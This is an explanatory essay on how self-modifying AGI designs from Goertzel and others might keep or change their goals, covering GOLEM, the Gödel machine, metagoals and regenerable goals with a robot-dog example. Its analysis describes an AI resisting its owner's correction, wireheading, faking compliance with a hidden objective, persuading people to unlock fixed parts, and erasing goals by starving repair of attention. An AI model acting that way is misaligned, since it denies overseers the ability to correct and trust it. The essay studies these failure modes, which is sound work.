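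But the negative of the last column is a utility function. It equals zero, its maximum, when every need is within its band, and falls as any need moves outside it. An agent that always chose the option with the highest expected value of this function would be a utility maximizer, and it would behave just like a well-run regulator. Mikeda and Goertzel come close to saying this when they write that the agent stays silent because silence "maximizes overall need regulation". A target range therefore rules out utility functions in which more is always better, but not utility functions in general.

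The reply is correct, but the shape of the function still matters. Anyone worried about an AI pursuing one goal without limit should prefer a function that is flat at the top. When all its needs are within their bands, an agent with such a function gains nothing by pushing any of them higher, so it is free to engage in the undirected activity the designers wanted.

How much protection a target range gives depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A dog whose urges respond only to its present hunger will eat and then stop, but one with the same target range that wants to be sure of never going hungry may hoard the rest of the food and guard it, because it can always make a future shortage slightly less likely. OpenPsi's urges respond to the present state of a need. Yet the 2014 book words the top-level goals as getting rewards, learning new things and staying alive "now and in the future",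 so a capable planner with those goals might behave more like the second dog.

### Code without results

Mikeda and Goertzel present their architecture as a design with some of the mathematics worked out, not as "a complete implemented system", and they report no experiments. They have not yet connected their scoring rule to MetaMo's stability guarantee, and they say more about which kinds of actions the agent should consider than about how it would generate them. They acknowledge that a system might learn to fake compliance while pursuing a hidden objective, and in response they propose keeping records of its motives and actions that people can inspect.

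Some related code exists. In *OpenCog Hyperon: OpenPSI*, a contributor describes a working port of OpenPsi's model of needs to Hyperon. A post on the Hyperon developer forum, *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, points to a code repository for MetaMo but gives no test results. For their own architecture, Mikeda and Goertzel recommend building one stage at a time, to avoid "a grand unified motivational system that never becomes operational".

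## Could a self-modifying system keep one fixed goal?

Because OpenCog's goals are Atoms, a system that learned to rewrite its own network could rewrite its goals too. In 2010 Goertzel sketched a design meant to prevent this, which he later named GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. GOLEM puts the goal in a separate component that the system can't edit, and lets most of the rest change. Goertzel thought such a system could probably keep its goal however intelligent it became. But he published only an informal argument for this, and there is no public record of anyone building a GOLEM.

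### How a goal can drift

Goertzel (2008) called the problem "goal drift" in a paper he described as speculation written in equations. Suppose the dog's program has a slow method of judging whether the owner is pleased, and it rewrites itself to run faster by checking only for the words "good dog". The next version simplifies the check again. If each revision kept 99% of the goal's meaning from the version before, about 37% of the original meaning would remain after a hundred revisions.

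A system might also change its goal on purpose. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes the worry that a highly intelligent system could switch to a goal that is easier to achieve and so escape its designers' control. The paper also cites Steve Omohundro's 2008 counterargument that an intelligent agent has a reason to protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. For example, a dog that wants to please its owner should refuse a change that would make it only want to nap.

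Omohundro's argument works for changes whose effects the system understands. The dog that adopted the quick check was wrong about what the check measured. It wasn't trying to change its goal, but wanting to keep the goal would not have helped it notice the mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a proof that an AI would keep trying to maximize its original goal function as it modified itself. The proof would cover only the AI's own thinking and would not guarantee a good outcome in the world. In the blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), Goertzel replied that this shouldn't be so hard if part of the program's structure is fixed. He called a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period, and he treated steadfastness as a separate problem from choosing a good goal.

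The post's title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals. Goertzel realized that his design already had such a monitor. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) dates a draft under the name GOLEM to the same year as the post. The journal article followed in 2014.

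### The parts of GOLEM

GOLEM is a "meta-architecture", a structure that wraps around another AI design and controls how that design changes. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) lists eight parts of GOLEM. All but the Memory Manager were already in the 2010 post.

| Part | What it receives | What it produces | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | A possible future world, including the system's own internal state | A score for how well that world fulfills the goal | No |
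| Historical Repository | Records of the system's states and actions, and of its surroundings | Past data for testing | Contents yes, structure no |
| Operating Program | The current situation | The system's actions | Yes |
| Predictor | A candidate Operating Program and a possible future world | The odds that the program leads to that world | Yes |
| Searcher | A standard for judging programs | A program that does well by that standard | Yes |
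| Memory Manager | New observations and actions | Decisions about what to store and what to delete | Yes |
| Tester | A candidate Predictor and past data | An estimate of how good the Predictor is | No |
| Metaprogram | Candidate programs and their scores | The choice of which programs to use | No |

The last column describes what Goertzel calls a fixed GOLEM. In an adaptive GOLEM, everything may change with experience.

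The Metaprogram evaluates each changeable part using another part. It evaluates an Operating Program by combining the Predictor's odds with the Goal Evaluator's scores. It evaluates a Searcher by the quality of the programs it finds, which also depends on the Predictor, and a Predictor by the Tester's results. These evaluations all ultimately depend on the Goal Evaluator, the Tester and the stored records. The Metaprogram also divides computing resources among the searches, using a fixed rule.

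OpenCog could supply the first version of GOLEM's Operating Program, Predictor, Searcher and Memory Manager, but Goertzel calls it "merely" the initial condition. GOLEM could discard OpenCog's attention economy, cognitive schematics and drives if it found something that scored better.

### From a proposed program to an adopted one

Suppose a robot dog runs on GOLEM, with the goal of pleasing its owner. The Goal Evaluator gives 1 to a future in which the owner is pleased, 0.4 to one in which the owner is indifferent and 0 to one in which the owner is upset. Goertzel also required the goal to include preserving the meta-architecture, so the Evaluator gives 0 to any future in which one of the fixed parts is damaged. (The scores and probabilities are invented.)

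The Metaprogram sets the Searcher looking for a better Operating Program, and the Searcher comes back with two candidates. One plans faster than the current program. The other would have the dog open its own case and install a new Goal Evaluator that gives every future a 1. The Predictor estimates the odds of each kind of future, and the Metaprogram works out each program's expected score in the same way as an expected utility:

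| Program | Owner pleased | Indifferent | Upset | Fixed parts damaged | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current program | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Faster planner | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 |
| New Goal Evaluator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Metaprogram adopts the faster planner and rejects the replacement Evaluator, even though the dog would be a complete success by the new Evaluator's standard. It uses the current Evaluator's scores, so it measures the change against the goal that the change would remove.

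The faster planner now controls the dog, and the Memory Manager stores what happens. Later, the Searcher proposes a new Predictor. The Tester backtests it, which means checking how well it would have predicted past events. If the old Predictor gave an average probability of 0.65 to what happened over 200 stored episodes, and the new one gives 0.70, the Metaprogram adopts the new one and will use it to judge the next Operating Program.

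This arrangement handles one kind of drift well. In the "good dog" example, each version of the goal was copied from the previous one, so small errors built up. A fixed GOLEM avoids this buildup by comparing every new program with the same original Goal Evaluator.

In the 2010 list, a new Operating Program takes over based only on a prediction. The 2023 overview of Hyperon describes a more cautious version, in which the system runs systematic tests before it updates its code and can go back to the earlier code if the update doesn't work. Restoring the earlier code doesn't undo what the system did while running the new code.

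### Why the goal was supposed to survive

Goertzel had worked through part of a proof when he wrote the 2010 post, but other work distracted him, and he published the idea as a conjecture. In steps, the argument is roughly:

1. The Goal Evaluator correctly scores possible futures by the original goal.
2. The goal includes keeping the meta-architecture intact.
3. The Metaprogram adopts whichever Operating Program has the highest expected score.
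4. Programs that would damage the meta-architecture therefore score badly, and the Metaprogram refuses them.
5. Nobody interferes with the hardware.
6. So the system keeps its architecture, including the Goal Evaluator, while it becomes better at achieving the goal.

Goertzel stated two assumptions, that the Goal Evaluator does its job correctly and that "no one messes with the underlying hardware". If "no one" includes the system itself, the conclusion is close to trivial, because nothing can change the fixed parts. If it doesn't, the system must refuse to tamper with itself, and the argument depends on its fourth step. That step requires the Predictor to recognize which programs would lead to tampering, an assumption Goertzel didn't list.

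The Predictor will certainly make some mistakes, and the search for better programs tends to select programs that it overrates. Suppose the Searcher tries 1,000 programs, each with a true value of 0.70, and the Predictor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest-rated program will typically score about 0.86. The dog's current program is worth 0.72, so the Metaprogram would replace it with a slightly worse program that the Predictor rates much higher. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A more powerful Searcher makes it worse by trying more programs. The same thing can happen with safety, because a program whose dangers the Predictor misses will score higher than an equally good one whose dangers it detects.

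The Tester is supposed to check the Predictor's accuracy, but it can only use past events. If the dog has never been near the computer that runs it, the repository holds no episodes about what happens when the dog chews the cables. Two Predictors that disagree only about the cables will get the same test score. A system that is becoming far more intelligent will keep facing situations like this, because its new abilities let it do things that none of its earlier versions could.

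The system can also change its stored records indirectly. The structure of the repository is fixed, but the Memory Manager decides what goes into it, and the Metaprogram can replace the Memory Manager. A new Memory Manager that deleted records of failed predictions would make every Predictor seem more accurate. Goertzel's list doesn't specify how the Metaprogram should judge a Memory Manager.

The 2021 description is also somewhat inconsistent about what the Metaprogram may replace. It calls the Goal Evaluator "potentially fixed", but includes it among the programs for which the Metaprogram looks for good candidates. That makes sense for an adaptive GOLEM, but in a fixed one it would remove the first step of the argument.

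### Keeping the goal or stopping

Goertzel later widened the definition of steadfastness so that a system also counts as steadfast if it stops acting altogether. This change fits the two separate aims of his journal article *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014), which were to make AGI "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". Shutting down prevents a system from doing good, but also from pursuing the wrong goal.

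The lists of components contain no rule for when to stop. A simple one would be to make "do nothing" a permanent candidate for the Operating Program, so that the dog would sit still whenever every active program looked worse than inaction. This would still depend on the Predictor detecting that something was wrong. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it would be for a dog in the middle of a road, and even more so for a system that runs a hospital.

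### A goal that was wrong from the start

GOLEM would preserve a bad goal as reliably as a good one. Suppose the programmers define "pleased" as smiling, and the owner can't smile for a week after dental surgery. A fixed GOLEM would keep looking for ways to make the owner smile. It might understand that the programmers meant something else, but the Goal Evaluator would give it no credit for acting on what they meant.

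In the 2010 post, Goertzel suggested that preserving a formally defined goal was "probably not that hard" with some limits on self-modification. He thought the really hard problem was building a Goal Evaluator that updates the goal's details as the world changes while keeping to its spirit. He admitted that this "spirit" is very subjective.

One option was a second Goal Evaluator to supervise the first, which Goertzel called the Chinese Grandparent. The second would need supervision too, so the series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or hard-wired code. Another option was Coherent Aggregated Volition, Goertzel's proposal for combining the values of many people by computer. Under this proposal, the Goal Evaluator would follow human values as they changed. Goertzel expected a superhuman AI to change what people want, so such a system would eventually move away from the original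 human goals in unpredictable directions.

So an evaluator handles mistakes in the goal best when it doesn't hold the goal fixed. A commenter, Bob Mottram, said more bluntly that inflexible goals put a system on a certain path to extinction. Goertzel tended to agree about the long run but thought a medium-term strategy was still worth having, because if the system stayed loyal to humanity's collective goals for long enough, people could become godlike gradually, perhaps over a thousand years, and still be themselves.

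A fixed evaluator also has difficulty reading the Predictor's output. Suppose the Goal Evaluator looks for a person called "owner", and a much more advanced Predictor describes the future as movements of particles, with no people in it. Somebody has to translate the new description into the old terms. If the system writes the translation, it is in effect rewriting the goal, even though the Evaluator's code hasn't changed.

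### Interfering from the outside

Another commenter, Tim Tyler, thought the first thing to prove about a system like GOLEM was that it won't "wirehead", which means giving itself a perfect score without doing the job. Goertzel replied that the system could do this only by changing the meta-architecture or the Goal Evaluator. A proof that neither changes would also rule out wireheading.

The reply is right about direct tampering, but a faulty Predictor could still lead GOLEM to favor faked evidence of success. GOLEM's Evaluator scores predicted worlds rather than sensor readings, so an agent gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a smiling teacher if the Predictor correctly forecasts that the real teacher isn't smiling. But the Tester can compare predictions only with the records, which contain what the dog's camera saw. A Predictor that forecasts camera images and treats them as the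 world will test as well as one that forecasts what is really there, unless the records include a case where the two differed. With the wrong Predictor, the Evaluator would give a high score to holding up a photograph, even though no fixed part had changed.

Preserving the architecture also needs a carefully chosen weight. Suppose the Goal Evaluator took off only 0.1 for damage to a fixed part. A program that was sure to please the owner and disable the Tester would then score 0.9, beating the faster planner's 0.8. The penalty therefore has to be heavy, but a heavy penalty gives the dog a strong reason to stop anyone from altering its fixed parts, including an owner who has just discovered the mistake about smiling. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's argument that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal. GOLEM would make a form of self-preservation part of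 the goal itself.

Even if all the fixed parts survive, the Operating Program might not share their goal. The Metaprogram selects programs by their predicted results, and a program with a different goal could produce good results for years. In Goertzel's terms, the explicit goal would stay in the Evaluator, while the implicit goal of whatever controls the dog could be different. The Evaluator scores internal program states as well as the outside world, so in principle it could give low scores to programs with bad goals, but it would first have to recognize a bad goal in the code of a program more intelligent than itself.

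### What it would cost

GOLEM has to predict the consequences of every program it considers. If the Searcher proposes 1,000 candidates, the Predictor samples 10,000 futures for each, and each sample takes a millisecond, one round takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. A millisecond is an optimistic estimate even for simulating a kitchen, and simulating a world that contains a superintelligent agent would take longer.

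The obvious remedy is to use heuristics that search the promising programs and sample the likely futures. Goertzel intended any practical version to do this, but he conceded that it wasn't clear how much he would have to assume about the heuristics to prove anything interesting without "hideously complex proofs". The journal article therefore calls its argument "informal but careful" and concludes only that GOLEM "may be capable" of preserving its goals. By 2021 Goertzel was also saying that it could be hard to show that such a system would improve itself at a useful rate.

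### The Gödel machine asks for a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine is a stricter answer to the same problem. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code and utility function, and searches for proofs about itself. It rewrites its code only when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, and that making it now is better than continuing to search for other changes.

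The Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, including its axioms and proof searcher, if it first proves that the change is worthwhile. This requirement protects the goal, because a new utility function would seldom be a provable improvement when judged by the current one. GOLEM, by contrast, accepts the faster planner because 0.80 is more than 0.72, and relies on its fixed parts to limit the damage if the estimate is wrong.

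A proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning, such as the optimizer's curse, but not mistakes in the axioms. If the axioms state that a smile means the owner is pleased, the Gödel machine will treat a proof that an action produces smiles as proof that it pleases the owner. The machine has the same problem as GOLEM when its goal is badly written, and nearly the same problem when its model of the world is wrong.

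When a reader asked about the comparison in 2010, Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible". His colleague Nil Geisweiller was more sympathetic. In 2008 Geisweiller described Goertzel's AGI design as essentially an approximate Gödel machine, and Goertzel agreed, though he thought this was rather faint praise for such an elaborate architecture. In the Hyperon overview by Goertzel and colleagues, Geisweiller suggests that a system could begin with very simple changes, such as adjusting one parameter, where a proof is short enough to find, and learn from each success how to find longer proofs. Some of what it learned from reasoning about the outside world might also help it reason about itself.

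According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), practical self-improving systems built on large language models have replaced proofs with empirical evaluation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, modifies its own source code and selects new versions by their benchmark results, which makes it closer to GOLEM than to the original Gödel machine. The paper warns that better benchmark results alone don't establish safety, or improvement on anything outside the tests. GOLEM's Tester has the same weakness because it relies on past records.

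### A design for later

GOLEM was never central to the OpenCog project. Goertzel and colleagues moved the chapter about it from *Engineering General Intelligence* to an online appendix, with other material they didn't consider critical to the book's key ideas. In 2021 Goertzel still treated implementing GOLEM as future work, and thought it was more urgent, and possibly harder, to first build ethical AI systems below the human level. In 2023 he and his colleagues wrote that the existing Hyperon systems lacked many abilities of an ordinary one-year-old.

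By then Goertzel was also less attached to the fixed version. He granted that it was better suited to safety proofs, but thought it peculiar to constrain an advanced system forever with rules written by far less advanced minds. The Hyperon overview calls it "more interesting" to let the top-level goals change too, usually much more slowly than the rest of the system. Some theorists expected such a system to end up with a pathological goal like megalomania. Goertzel suspected it would tend toward compassion, but admitted that this was intuition, not a rigorous result. His 2024 paper *Metagoals* treats a moderate rate of goal change as an acceptable aim alongside stability.

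Some self-modification has already occurred, though GOLEM's safeguards have not been tried. In his newsletter, Goertzel describes an OmegaClaw agent called Max that related an abstract mathematical paper about honesty to its own past behavior and then modified itself accordingly.

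## What did later proposals put in place of a fixed goal?

Goertzel first proposed replacing a fixed goal with goals that could change, subject to metagoals, which are goals about how a system's other goals may change. He later proposed goals that a damaged system could rebuild for itself. His mathematics helps explain when a system's goals would stabilize, but it gives much less assurance that they would stabilize near the ones people chose.

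### A goal that includes its own improvement

In a 2020 blog post, Goertzel considered a goal with three parts: achieve something good, create an improved version of this goal in the same spirit, and fulfill the improved version. His example of something good was a world where all sentient beings have plenty of growth, joy and choice. A system with this goal would create a series of goals, each meant to improve on the last. If each version keeps the spirit of the one before, the whole series should keep the spirit of the original, but Goertzel recognized that small errors could add up.

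Goertzel asked whether the series of improved goals would converge, so that later versions barely differed from one another. The limit would be a goal that stays the same when improved. No finite goal can do this, because every improvement adds something, but an infinite one can, just as putting a 1 in front of an endless list of 1s gives the same list. He modeled such goals with a version of set theory in which sets can contain themselves, and sketched a way to measure the distance between two of them by turning each into a fractal.

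He illustrated this with the Koch snowflake, which starts as a triangle and gains smaller and smaller triangular bumps. The first bumps are about 29% of the original triangle's side length in height, and the tenth set only about 0.0015%. After ten rounds the shape hardly changes any more, but it no longer looks like a triangle, and its area has grown by 60%.

A very powerful AGI far along in such a series might therefore keep its goal roughly constant as it continued to improve itself. An AGI with human-like goals would be near the start, where one version can differ greatly from the next. Goertzel knew of no reason to think its goals would avoid radical drift, and people might not recognize them by the time they became steady.

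Goertzel came to a similar view after more mathematical work. In the 2026 interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Liron Shapira that a beneficial superintelligence could probably keep its goals while modifying itself. He had not found a way to prove this for a system of barely human intelligence. A superintelligence might simulate the effects of a change before making it, while a weaker system has to guess much more.

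### The case against locks and guards

By December 2024, Goertzel had turned against relying on fixed parts like those in GOLEM. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* considers four common suggestions: make part of the AI unchangeable, put guardrails in its motivational system, appoint another AI as its guardian, or have several AIs watch one another. Goertzel expected none of them to work for systems at or above the human level, for four reasons:

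- The parts of a system that can change will often find ways around the parts that can't.
- Human goals are ambiguous and keep evolving, so a precise copy of them probably won't be coherent.
- An AI that deals with people and other AIs can ask, bribe or persuade them to change its "unchangeable" parts.
- Extra watchers help only if they have suitable motives themselves.

A robot dog illustrates the third reason. Even if it can't open its own case, it can still bring a child the screwdriver to open it. Goertzel states the reasons briefly and mostly relies on his earlier writing to support them. They are good reasons not to depend on a lock alone, but a lock may still be worth having even if it sometimes fails.

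The first reason also applies to Goertzel's alternative, a metagoal, because the rest of a changing system might work around that restriction too. He includes this among the ways his plan could fail.

### Making each change smaller than the last

A system with a metagoal would spend most of its effort on its ordinary goals and some on managing how those goals change. Under goal stability, the top-level goals settle and then barely change, while moderated goal evolution lets them keep changing indefinitely, but only at a modest pace.

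For goal stability, the metagoal tells the system to make each change in its goals smaller than the one before:

latest change < c × previous change

Here c is a number below 1, and the size of each change is the distance between the old goal and the new one, by some agreed measure. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.9, the second must be below 0.9 and the third below 0.81.

Goertzel connects this rule to the contraction mapping theorem, which ECAN's designers had also used. The theorem concerns a function that brings any two points closer together. Suppose two copies of a dog start with goals a distance of 1 apart, and every round of self-modification multiplies the gap by 0.9:

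| Rounds | Distance between the two copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 44 | 0.01 |

Both copies approach the same fixed point, a state that the function leaves unchanged. The theorem applies only if the function is the same at every step and shrinks the distance between every pair of states by at least the factor c. The space of states must also be complete, meaning that a sequence whose members get closer and closer together always has a limit inside the space.

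A real AI operates in an unpredictable world, so Goertzel replaces single states with probability distributions and requires shrinkage only on average. The fixed point then becomes a steady pattern of behavior. The goals still move slightly, in what he calls a "tremor", because new events keep causing changes that the metagoal then damps.

However, a system can meet the metagoal without the theorem applying. The metagoal compares one system's latest change with its previous change, while the theorem compares two systems. A dog devoted to food and a dog devoted to its owner could each make smaller and smaller changes and settle close to where they started. Both would meet the metagoal, but they would stay about as far apart as they were at the start, so the theorem would not apply.

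If the theorem did apply, it would create a different problem, because the goals that programmers gave an AI would make no difference in the long run. Every starting point leads to the same fixed point, so a kind AI and a cruel one that followed the same function would end up with the same pattern of goals. That pattern would be stable, but someone who had carefully chosen the original goals would be unlikely to want it.

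Small changes can also add up to a large one. With a first change of 1 and a factor of 0.9, the total is at most:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The goals could end up ten times as far from where they started as the first change took them.

Goertzel lists seven ways his argument could fail. The system might put too little effort into the metagoal, or random disturbances might overwhelm it. A rare catastrophe could undo a long period of stability. The distance measure might miss something important. For example, if it compared only the wording of "the owner is pleased", it would miss a change in the dog's idea of "pleased". The system might react to small causes with sudden jumps, or switch among several stable sets of goals. Self-modification might gradually weaken the metagoal's influence.

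More flexible versions let the metagoal change too, and then the distance measure, provided that these changes also keep shrinking. The rule uses the same measure for the latest change and the previous one, so a system can't pass just by adopting a measure that makes every distance look smaller. It could still pass with a measure that doesn't count the kind of change the system is making. Goertzel handles the changing measure by imagining a permanent "super-metric" for analyzing the system from outside. He doesn't prove that changes that shrink by the system's own measures would also shrink by the super-metric.

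### A speed limit for goals

Some versions of moderated goal evolution require only a limit k on how far the goals may move in each period, without any shrinkage. Goertzel uses Schauder's theorem to argue that such a system would still settle into a steady pattern. The theorem guarantees a fixed point for a continuous function that maps a compact, convex set into itself.

For an AI, continuity means that a small change in its current state only slightly changes the odds of its later behavior. Convexity means that a blend of two workable patterns of behavior is also workable. Compactness means, roughly, that a finite list of template states can come close to every state the system might reach. A limit on the system's hardware might ensure compactness for a while.

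Schauder's theorem covers many functions that don't bring points closer together, but it guarantees less. There may be several fixed points, and the system may never reach any of them. For example, repeatedly rotating a disc by a quarter turn leaves the center fixed, but every other point keeps circling.

Goertzel's system would have to search for a steady state. It could divide the possible versions of itself into regions, simulate a few from each, and look more closely wherever the simulated versions changed least. A machine-learning model could guess which regions were worth trying. He thinks this method suits minds with enormous computing resources. As a useful side effect, he expects the system to stay simple enough to understand itself, because the search would not work otherwise.

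A speed limit and a rule of shrinking changes allow very different amounts of drift. This table gives the farthest the goals could move from where they began:

| Number of changes | Shrinking changes (first change 1, factor 0.9) | Speed limit of 0.1 per change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |

Limiting how fast the goals can change is safer at first, but over a long period it allows any amount of drift unless the compact set is small. It does give people time to notice how the goals are changing.

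The fixed-point theorems are established mathematics, but Goertzel only sketches the arguments that a self-modifying AI would satisfy their conditions. This applies to the average shrinkage, the versions with a changing metagoal or measure, the search for a steady state and the claim about self-understanding. He writes that the paper gestures "in the direction of possible formal proofs".

In practice, Goertzel expects systems to mix these rules. One hybrid uses moderated evolution by default and falls back on goal stability when the situation is too uncertain. If the system does badly at its goals for long enough, it loosens the limits. If it can't survive or grow under either rule, it may set both aside. These exceptions make sense for a system in a changing world, but they also let an AI abandon a goal that is merely difficult.

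### MetaMo's bound of 0.25

MetaMo, the motivational framework with two overgoals, has a stability condition that allows some slack. Mikeda and Goertzel state it as:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε

Here x and y are two motivational states, F is one full update and d is the distance between states. The factor c is below 1, and ε is a small extra difference that each update may add.

Applying the condition repeatedly shows how far apart two copies of an agent can remain. After n updates, the distance is at most:

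cⁿ × starting distance + ε × (1 + c + c² + … + cⁿ⁻¹)

The first term approaches zero, and the sum in the second approaches 1 / (1 − c), so the long-run limit is ε / (1 − c). With c at 0.8 and ε at 0.05, the limit is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. Two copies that start a distance of 1 apart can be at most 0.85 apart after one update, 0.50 after five and 0.33 after ten. Copies that start identical could drift apart, but never by more than 0.25.

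The limit depends heavily on c. If c is 0.98 and the slack stays the same, the limit is 2.5, ten times as large.

Under MetaMo's rule for blending old and new motives, smaller steps make c larger. If two copies of an agent each move a tenth of the way toward the same new state, 90% of the gap between them remains, compared with 60% if each moves four tenths of the way. High individuation makes the steps smaller, so a cautious agent is harder to push off course but takes longer to recover.

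The bound also depends on both copies receiving the same input. Suppose a persuasive user gradually leads CompanionAgent to value flattery. Two copies that have the same conversation might stay within 0.25 of each other throughout, yet both come to value flattery. The condition limits the effect of a small initial difference between the copies, but it doesn't stop the user from changing the values of both.

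### Delete the goal and see what happens

By July 2026, Goertzel was asking what it means for a system to have a goal. *Goals That Grow Back* describes three increasingly strong answers. A goal is stored if some expression of it exists in the system. It is stable if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't carry the system away from the goal. The system possesses the goal if it would rebuild the goal after losing it.

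Goertzel's test for whether a system possesses a goal is to delete the goal and see whether the system derives it again. Suppose someone removes the Atom "the owner is pleased" from the dog's memory. If the dog had only stored the goal, it would stop trying to please its owner, but if it possessed the goal, it would derive it again from its memories of praise and its habit of watching the owner's face. To pass the test, the goal must also influence the dog's behavior again.

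Goertzel argues that people usually pass this test because a person's honesty affects what she notices and remembers and how she sees herself. He thinks most current AI systems fail it, because a language model follows the goal in its prompt and could just as easily follow the opposite one. This is a little unfair, since developers also train values into language models, and a model trained to be honest won't necessarily start lying when someone deletes a sentence about honesty from its prompt. But if someone damaged the trained values, an ordinary model would have no process for repairing them.

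Goertzel believes that OmegaClaw agents can possess goals because the goals they pursue spread through their long-term memory, which then guides how they act and change themselves. He thinks agents built on OpenClaw, a simpler system that runs a language model in a loop, possess goals to a much lesser degree. He bases these views on his impressions from working with the agents, not on a deletion test.

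The idea has an older basis in the OpenCog design. In his 2012 overview of CogPrime, Goertzel claimed that the system could rebuild a forgotten concept from its associations. If the dog lost its Atom for "dinner time", the Atoms for the table, the owner and the chicken would still tend to become important together. Map formation could then create a new node for the group.

Rebuilding a goal is harder than rebuilding a concept because the 2026 proposal must also restore the links that let the goal affect decisions. Without any promises of payment, a new "the owner is pleased" Atom would represent an idea but wouldn't influence what the dog did. The proposal also resembles Goertzel's 2007 plan to record implicit goals as explicit ones. If the dog still behaved as if it wanted to please its owner, it could use that behavior as evidence for recording the goal again.

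### A dial for how secure a goal is

Goertzel describes a measure of how far a system is from possessing a goal securely. The measure is zero when the goal is fully integrated into the system and controls its behavior. It rises as memories disappear or links to action break. To possess the goal, the system must keep lowering the measure through its normal activity, and damage must raise it only in proportion to the amount of damage. The most natural choice of measure is the expected time to recovery.

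Researchers could measure how well a goal recovers from damage by copying a system into a sandbox, damaging the copy in controlled ways and recording how long the goal takes to return. Goertzel uses the term "regenerative depth" for the amount and kind of damage a value can survive. Researchers could also leave some types of damage out of the first tests, then check whether the results predict the effects of those types. This makes the proposal much easier to test than most arguments about goal preservation.

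In Hyperon, each important value would get its own region of the knowledge network, containing the value, the memories it was learned from, the judgments that give it force and its links to decisions. Repair rules would restore a missing statement from the surviving memories, or reconnect a statement that no longer affected decisions. The system could measure the damage by counting what was missing or disconnected. If every repair step lowers that count, the repairs must eventually finish.

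The rules also need to give the same result regardless of the order in which they run. Suppose the dog loses its goal of pleasing the owner. Repair might produce the goal of getting praised if it begins with memories of hearing "good dog", but the goal of making the owner happy if it begins with memories of the owner laughing. There are finitely many ways for the rules to conflict, so a program can check them all. Goertzel concludes that a system with such a conflict never held one definite value. The check could therefore help distinguish a dog that wants praise from one that cares about its owner.

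### Why checks and repair need each other

Goertzel calls the checkpoint for deliberate self-modifications the "gate" and the network from which a goal can regrow the "weave". The gate can't stop slow losses from forgetting, corrupted memory or quiet tampering, because these don't pass through it, so a system also needs the weave. It still needs the gate because a single deliberate modification could be too large for the weave to repair, and everything could be lost.

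The outcome depends on whether repair can keep up with the damage from repeated changes. Suppose each self-modification adds 0.2 to the damage, and the system has time to repair half of the total before the next one. The damage right after a change settles at 0.4, since repair brings it down to 0.2 and the next change adds 0.2. If the system can repair only 0.1 each time, the damage grows by 0.1 with every change. After a few dozen changes the goal could be gone, even though each change looked as harmless as the one before.

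Whether the gate allows a change should therefore depend on the system's current condition. If the goal can recover from any reading up to 0.5, the gate can allow a change of 0.2 when the dial is at 0.2, but should block the same change when the dial is at 0.4.

This result has a useful consequence, which Goertzel credits to an AI agent called Protomega. If repair is reliable, individual changes no longer have to bring the system closer to its goals, because the repairs between them do that. How freely a system can change itself then depends partly on the time between changes. Doubling that time in the example would let the system repair three quarters of the damage instead of half, so each change could add 0.3 and the reading would still peak at 0.4.

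The 2026 post describes the metagoal as reducing the distance between the system and its intended goals. This is a better rule than the formula printed in 2024, which only makes successive changes smaller. But to apply it, the system needs a record of its intended goals. Either the system can rewrite that record, in which case the distance can be zero even when the goals are wrong, or it can't, and the design has a fixed part again.

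### How to erase a goal without touching it

Repairing a goal takes processing time, and in Hyperon's attention economy, repair must compete for that time with everything else the system does. Goertzel points out that an attacker could erase a goal by depriving its repair process of attention.

Suppose 100 links support the dog's goal of pleasing its owner, and ordinary forgetting removes four a day. Repair can restore ten a day when it has enough attention, so the goal is normally safe. Then the house fills with surprising noises and strangers, either because someone arranges it or because the month happens to be busy. If the attention system rewards surprise, as it did in the 2016 experiment, attention goes to the noises and strangers instead of to repair. After 25 days all the links are gone, along with the material for rebuilding the goal, and a programmer checking for edits to the goal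 would find none.

Goertzel proposes guaranteeing repair a minimum share of resources instead of making it compete for them. That would close this route, but the guarantee would need protection, because a system that can rewrite how it allocates resources can also rewrite the guarantee. Protecting it with an unchangeable rule would be open to the objections Goertzel himself raised in 2024. A gate that blocked any cut to repair's share would be more flexible, provided the system couldn't persuade it to allow one.

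### When the damage was a correction

A reader of the post raised a serious objection with Goertzel. The dial detects movement away from the goal the system currently tends to restore, but it can't distinguish damage from a justified change. The gate has the same limitation because it compares the size of a disruption with the system's capacity for repair. A system could therefore treat a correction as damage and restore the old goal.

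A system that is better at keeping a good goal is also harder to correct when its goal is bad. In the example of the owner who can't smile after dental surgery, her son deletes the dog's mistaken goal of making her smile and writes a better one. The dog still has years of memories that connect smiles with success, so its repair rules restore the old goal overnight. To make the correction last, he would also have to change the memories and links that support the old goal, and the gate is more likely to refuse such a large modification.

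Goertzel wants to prevent accidental or poorly considered changes to goals, but he doesn't want goals to be permanent. His own have changed. At 18 he thought he would never have children because they would distract him from research, and he now has five. He proposes that a planned change come with a map from the old structure to the new one, so that the repair rules can reattach things in the right places. The map could help a correction survive, but somebody would still have to decide whether the correction is justified.

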